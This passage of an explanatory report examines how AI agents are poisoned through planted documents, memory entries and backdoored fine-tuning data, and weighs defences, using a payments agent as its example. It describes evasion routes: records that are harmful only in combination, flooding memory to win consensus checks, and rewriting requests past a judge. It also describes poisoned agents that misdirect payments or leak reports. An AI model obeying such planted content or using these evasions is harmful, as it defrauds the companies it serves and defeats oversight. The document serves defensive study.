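| 65M | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3B | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger model. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoors survived post-training and worked better in larger models. A general preference for one company over another can show up in any answer about the two companies, so clean training may have more opportunity to change it than to change a backdoor, which appears only when triggered. Neither study tested models of commercial size.

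Poisoned fine-tuning sets are the least documented outside research. Researchers built all the sets described earlier, and none of those sets went into an agent that the public used. A company that trained an agent on such a set might not find out, since the poisoned agents in those experiments did their ordinary work well.

### How much does the lack of reports prove?

O'Flaherty (November 2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told her that the demonstrations so far came mainly from researchers. His view that the threat is still rare carries some weight because people in his line of work have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats.

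A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none have happened, because the effects can be delayed. Kasabji notes that a planted fact may not influence an agent until weeks or months later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some of the attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction, and evaluations that checked one step at a time could miss them.

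For a case to become public, somebody has to notice the bad action, trace it to the poison and then publish the finding. If the accounts agent pays a thief, the company may see only a wrong account number, and blame a forged invoice or a careless clerk. Suppose that 20 companies had poisoned agents and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. (Both numbers are invented.)

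The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. If poisoned agents were misdirecting payments at thousands of companies, suppliers would complain, and some investigator would probably find the common cause. An attack that biases recommendations or copies a few documents produces no such complaints. Microsoft found the 50 promotional prompts because its researchers checked links in email traffic, and anyone could read the instructions in the web addresses. By contrast, only the company itself can see a false supplier rule in its private corpus.

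## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

The accounts company can check data when it enters a store, when the agent retrieves it and before the agent acts on it. How well each check works depends on whether the poison is an instruction, a false fact or a behaviour trained into the model.

### Recording where data came from

Provenance is a record of who submitted a piece of data, when, and through which system. A digital signature makes the record hard to forge. The sender's program uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

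A signed record of a document's origin doesn't show that its contents are true. If a thief breaks into a supplier's portal account and uploads his own bank details, the signature will still be valid. The recorded origin can also be misleading. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found arrived as the user's own messages, so an accurate record would list the user as their source.

Provenance is useful because it lets the company decide who may supply which facts. The company could keep supplier rules in a store that only two people in finance can edit and portal uploads in another, and have the agent take account numbers only from the first. An upload could then mislead the agent about prices but not about where to send money. Similar permissions would have kept most users from attempting the attack in *Oracle Poisoning*, where any logged-in user could edit the knowledge graph.

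Restricting who can write to the store adds work and delay, since someone in finance has to verify and enter every genuine change of bank details. Insiders and attackers with stolen logins can still get around the restriction. Poisoning experiments usually start with an attacker who can already get data into the store, so they don't measure how many attacks it would prevent.

Labels also have to carry over when an agent rewrites content. When an agent reads a portal upload and writes a note about it, the agent becomes the note's author. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry and keeps a graph of which retrieved entries influenced each new one. If an untrusted entry had enough influence, the new entry is also marked untrusted. This stopped all the attacks in three sets of tests and added less than a millisecond per operation. But the tests ran on a deterministic program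 built to isolate the mechanism, so they don't show how well the system can estimate influence inside a real agent. The guarantee also holds only if every link in the chain scores above an influence threshold, so an attacker would look for text that shapes a note but scores below it.

A company can also inspect the data itself, as the admission gate for hubs does. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that inspecting only the wording is unreliable because attackers can make planted documents relevant, fluent and plausible.

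### Answering from each document separately

A planted document can do more damage when the model reads it alongside the genuine ones, because its text can give the model reasons to disregard them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each document separately and then combining the answers.

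The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose a clerk asks which account to pay and the system retrieves five documents, one of them planted. The planted document has pushed out the lowest-ranked genuine one, which leaves four genuine documents. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leading and second answers among the genuine documents, and $k'$ the number of planted ones. The leading answer is certain to win if

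$$v_1 - v_2 > k',$$

because the attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the second answer, whatever his documents contain.

| Planted documents | What the genuine documents answer | Worst possible vote | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 give the right account | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 right, 1 out of date | 3 to 2, if the attacker backs the old account | Yes |
| 1 | 2 right, 1 out of date, 1 with no answer | 2 to 2 | No |
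| 2 | 3 right | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 right | 2 to 3 | No |

In the last row the attacker holds the majority, so the procedure that protected the clerk now returns the wrong account. One planted document can be enough if few genuine documents contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that for most NQ questions, only one of the top five passages contains the answer, so one planted document makes the vote 1 to 1.

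Votes work for multiple-choice questions, but free text can express one answer in many ways. For short written answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response, keeps those that appear in enough responses, and asks the model to answer again from the keywords alone. A keyword needs a count of at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of documents that yielded an answer. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so one planted document can't get a new word through. With five answers it is 1, and the attacker's word reaches the final prompt. The certification procedure as printed considers only words that occur in genuine answers, so it seems to miss this case unless the code handles it separately. Another version of RobustRAG combines the models' next-word probabilities instead of keywords.

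Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per question-answering dataset, with one of the ten retrieved passages planted. They could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. Against two actual attacks, the defended system gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time on short-answer questions, compared with up to 97% without the defence. Accuracy without an attack fell by 7 percentage points at worst on these questions, and responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. With five of the ten passages planted, they could no longer guarantee any correct answers.

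In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results when they compared RobustRAG with their own method. RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ from 76% to 45% when there was no attack. They appear to have retrieved five passages instead of ten, which leaves fewer passages for the vote, and they had an interest in a rival method doing badly.

Their results also illustrate a problem that *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) raises with using attack success rates to judge defences. With one PoisonedRAG document per question, RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's rate of giving the attacker's answer from 39% to 28%, but the rate of correct answers also fell, from 56% to 39%. A third of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. These count as successes for the defence when it is judged by attack success rate, even though a wrong answer of this kind might still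 leave a supplier unpaid.

### Why voting suits answers better than actions

RobustRAG relies on a single document being enough to answer the question. Paying an invoice may require the account from one document, the approval limit from another and the payment terms from a third, and a model given only one of them lacks the information to act. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only questions that need one passage. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG cut GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-document questions from 82% to 54% when there was no attack.

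Reading several documents together would restore the missing context but weaken the isolation. *Prevented is Not Protected* tests planted passages that are harmless alone and work only when combined with genuine evidence. Any grouping that shows the model both helps such an attack.

Voting is also harder to apply to sequences of actions. Five separate plans may contain different steps in different orders, and a vote on each step could assemble a plan that none of the documents supports. Splitting the task into small questions, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, would help with facts such as an account number. But the chance of having a guarantee for every decision falls as the number of decisions grows. If each of five decisions had an independent 71% chance of a guarantee, all five would have one only 18% of the time.

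### Using what the model already knows

TrustRAG, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, tries to remove planted documents before the model answers. It has two stages:

1. A clustering program splits the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings. Several documents written for the same false answer tend to lie close together, so TrustRAG discards a suspiciously tight group. It also compares the documents' wording, to avoid discarding genuine documents that happen to share a group with a single planted one.
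2. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents, discards those that conflict and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer on NQ under PoisonedRAG.

| Planted documents among five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
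| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

TrustRAG roughly doubled the response time. It still answered 83% of questions correctly when all five documents were planted. No genuine document was available, so the correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. The second stage also provided most of the protection when only one document was planted.

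The model's own knowledge is no help with a private fact. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions the model could answer only 3% of the time without retrieval. Even with no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. The paper's camouflaged-document attack then succeeded 23% of the time on NeoQA and 29% on HotpotQA. A supplier's bank account is even less likely to be in the model's training data, so TrustRAG might discard the genuine document along with the forged one.

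For the accounts company, trusting particular sources makes more sense than trusting the model's memory. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives reliable documents more weight when it samples them. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it also checks the documents for contradictions, then answers from a set in which no two contradict each other. If the finance department's register has a high reliability score, several portal uploads that agree with one another won't necessarily outvote it. But the scores have to come from a source an attacker can't influence, so this defence still depends on provenance.

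*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee, a limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined result. A small shift could still be harmful, for example if it changes one digit of a bank account number.

### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to agent memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the model reasons from each retrieved memory separately, and the system flags any memory that leads to reasoning different from the rest. The system stores the failures as lessons and uses them to correct later actions.

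*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. These figures warrant some caution because A-MemGuard compares memories after retrieval, while the survey describes a check that runs before memories enter the store.

Consensus has the same weakness here as in RobustRAG. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that floods the store with forged memories until they become the consensus and genuine memories diverge from it. A-MemGuard held up better against attacks that plant only a few records, such as MemoryGraft. It also needs more than one record to make a comparison. The adapted version used in the *MemForm* (2026) benchmark skips the check when there is only one record, and the accounts agent may well have only one note about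 a new supplier.

### Records that are harmless alone

A filter can also examine each record before the agent saves it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this with 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They divided the attacks into three levels:

- A single record contains the harmful claim, such as a false address for a company server.
- Several records are harmless alone but harmful together. One note might say that a supplier has two accounts, another that the second is preferred, and a third might give its number.
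- A record lies dormant until a particular task comes up, such as an instruction to send a copy of the month-end report to an outside address.

The table gives the share of cases in which the model's later response matched the attacker's aim, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Harmful together | Dormant | Accuracy on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
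| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Several of these defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated attacks that used one record, but many of the others still succeeded. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, because a filter that checks one record at a time can't account for what that record will mean alongside another. The argument is convincing for combined records but weaker for dormant ones, where the language-model judge cut success by three-quarters, about the same proportion as for single records. A dormant instruction, such as one to copy reports to a stranger at the end of the month, can look suspicious well before it takes effect.

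Preferring reliable sources did little against single or dormant records but worked fairly well against combinations of records, probably because such an attack fails if retrieval leaves out one of its parts. When the agent retrieved every part, the poison determined the response in 84% of cases. A company that filters records before saving them therefore also needs a check at retrieval, when the agent has all the parts. Combining the defences reduced accuracy by less than one point, but Gao and colleagues fixed the test cases in advance, so no attacker could adapt to them.

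### Shadow memory

Another option is to give a separate model its own record of what the agent has done. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep this record away from the agent. Before each action $a_t$, a memory manager $M$ updates the shadow memory $m$ with the latest step $s_{t-1}$, and a judge $J$ decides whether to allow the action:

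$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad (d_t, e_t) = J(a_t \mid m_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the decision and $e_t$ is the reason for it. If the judge rejects the action, the system stops the agent and gives the reason to a human operator. One small model with 4 billion parameters fills both roles.

This defence reduced the average success rate of attacks that hide instructions in an agent's environment from 49–59% to below 1% on three agent models. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by at most 3 percentage points. The training data included the same five types of attack as the test, so the result may not carry over to new types. In a separate test, a malicious user spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking tool calls, and the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%. An untrained version stopped all of these attacks, but only because it rejected every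 action.

A stronger attacker, who could read the shadow memory and the judge's reasons, used a coding agent to rewrite the request after each rejection. This raised the success rate to 25%. The percentages in this test are consistent with a sample of 24 attacks, so the number of successes may have risen from two to six. In one successful attack, the attacker wanted a confidential file deleted and claimed it was an outdated copy of an approved version stored elsewhere. Neither the memory manager nor the judge could check that claim. A forged notice of new bank details exploits the same weakness.

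Shadow memory hasn't been tested as a defence against poisoned memory, which Wang and colleagues place outside their scope. It starts empty with each task, so it has no record of the earlier session in which the poison arrived. The systematic survey argues that any defence limited to one session has this problem, because saving the poison looks like an ordinary write and recalling it looks like an ordinary read.

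### Keeping documents from choosing actions

CaMeL, the design proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, limits what data can do instead of trying to recognise bad data. It is a version of the Dual LLM pattern, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). In this pattern, one model plans without seeing outside data, and another reads outside data but can't call tools. For the accounts agent it could work like this:

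1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, looks up the supplier's account and pays the amount due.
2. The reading model extracts the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice, and the account number from the supplier rule.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that account numbers may come only from the finance department's store.

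Under CaMeL, a hidden command in a price list might make the model that reads it return a wrong price, but it can't add a payment to the agent's program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents facing hidden instructions, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Those defences were easy to beat. One of them, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, but an adaptive attack still succeeded against it 86% to 98% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests.

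The design makes open-ended work harder. If a clerk asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's email requires, the planning model can't write the steps in advance, because they depend on what the email says. Developers also have to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of the restricted Python used for the plans make it difficult to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

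Separating data from instructions doesn't stop the program from using a false account number. The program already includes a payment step, so a forged number changes who gets paid without changing any step. The policy in step 4 would block a number from the supplier portal, but not one that an attacker had put in the finance store.

The separation also doesn't remove a backdoor. If the trigger is in the clerk's request, the planning model receives it and may write a harmful program. A trigger printed on an invoice should do less damage, because only the reading model receives it and that model has no tools. The reading model could still return the wrong account number, and the policy would have to catch the error. These predictions follow from the design, but the studies of agent backdoors described earlier didn't test them.

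### Permissions and confirmation

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The accounts agent's payment tool might accept a supplier's name and an amount but no account number, and ordinary software would look up the account in the finance register. A forged document, false memory or backdoor then couldn't redirect a payment to a different account unless the attacker could also change the register. A daily limit would reduce the loss from payments for false amounts.

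Permissions work regardless of how the poisoned data got in, but they can't separate harmful uses of a tool the agent needs from legitimate ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, where a hidden instruction can make the agent leak data in a plausible message. The travel assistant in Palo Alto Networks' demonstration leaked bookings through its tool for reading web pages. Removing that tool would have stopped the leak, but the assistant would also have lost much of its intended function.

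Human confirmation suits actions that are rare, costly and hard to reverse. Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month and 10 of them involve a new bank account. If the agent asks about every payment, a clerk has 1,000 requests to approve and will probably stop reading them. If it asks only about new accounts, he has 10 and can telephone each supplier. (These numbers are invented.)

Human approval also depends on what the clerk is shown. A message that the payment matches the supplier's rule only repeats the forgery. A better message would show that the account differs from the one used for the last ten payments and ask the clerk to call a number already on file, not one from the new document. In Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration, the user approved the installation that poisoned the agent's memory because installing packages seemed a normal part of the task.

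Confirmation also works against a backdoor, provided that ordinary software sends the confirmation request. If the agent decides when to send it, a poisoned fine-tuning set can teach the agent not to ask.

### Undoing the damage

When the company discovers a wrong payment, it should first suspend the payment tool, since it may not yet know where the poison is. The work needed to remove the poison depends heavily on how it got in.

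Planted documents and vectors are the easiest to remove, since the company can delete the document or recompute the embeddings. The company still has to find any payments the agent made and any notes the agent wrote before the cleanup.

An agent's stored conclusions are harder to filter out than the facts behind them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents made an unsafe decision based on a withdrawn fact in 44% of 810 runs. A filter that removed the fact from the retrieved memories reduced this to zero. But when an agent had already acted on the fact and the system's normal process had saved its decision to memory, the unsafe rates over the next three decisions were 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8%, even with the filter. The filter removed the withdrawn fact but not the agent's conclusion from it, which looked like any other current record.

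These rates may be low because the normal process discarded much of what the agents wrote. Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 such records. When the researchers stored the decisions directly, as an application that logs its agent's work might do, all 356 remained in memory and none was marked as suspect.

A derivation graph like the one in *MemLineage* would let the company follow the poison from one note to the next. Without such a graph, it could try *MemAudit* (2026), which starts from a harmful action and works backwards to the memories that caused it. For this, the company must have been logging what the agent retrieved since before the attack. *MemAudit* also works less well when there are many poisoned memories, and its tests cover only two versions of MINJA.

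Poisoned training data is the hardest to undo, because the company has to clean the set and fine-tune an earlier model again. The computing itself may be affordable. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 5,000 cases of 4,000 tokens each, that is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^7) = 8.4 \times 10^{17}$$

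operations. Pretraining even the 4-billion-parameter model in Hu and colleagues' experiment took nearly 3,000 times as many.

Finding the poisoned cases costs more, since guardrail models missed most of the poisoned trajectories in *Malice in Agentland*. Huang and colleagues got uneven results when they tried to train the backdoor away without finding the poisoned cases. If the company can't identify them, it may have to discard the whole set and collect a new one. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, the company needs a different model and has to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing.

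### Defences against each route

| Defence | Planted documents | Planted vectors | Agent memory | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions and provenance | Keep out anyone without access, but a trusted source can be wrong | Prevent direct insertion | Help if labels survive rewriting | Exclude unknown contributors, but a company's own logs may carry an earlier attack |
| Checks on the data itself | Often miss fluent false facts | Catch many hubs, but miss groups aimed at one query | Catch single harmful records better than combinations | Miss most poisoned trajectories |
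| RobustRAG | Works for short answers if genuine answers clearly outnumber planted ones | Fails if planted vectors fill most of the top-k | Not designed for it | No effect |
| TrustRAG | Works for public facts, poorly for private ones | Untested | Not designed for it | No effect |
| A-MemGuard | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Fails if forged memories become the majority or there is only one record | No effect |
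| Shadow memory | Blocks many hidden instructions, but can't verify outside claims | Untested | Outside its scope | Untested |
| CaMeL | Stops hidden instructions from adding actions; false values need a policy on sources | The same | The same, if recalled notes count as untrusted | Limits some triggers in outside data, but not those in the user's request |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
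| Human confirmation | Works if the person checks an independent source | The same | The same | The same, if ordinary software sends the request |
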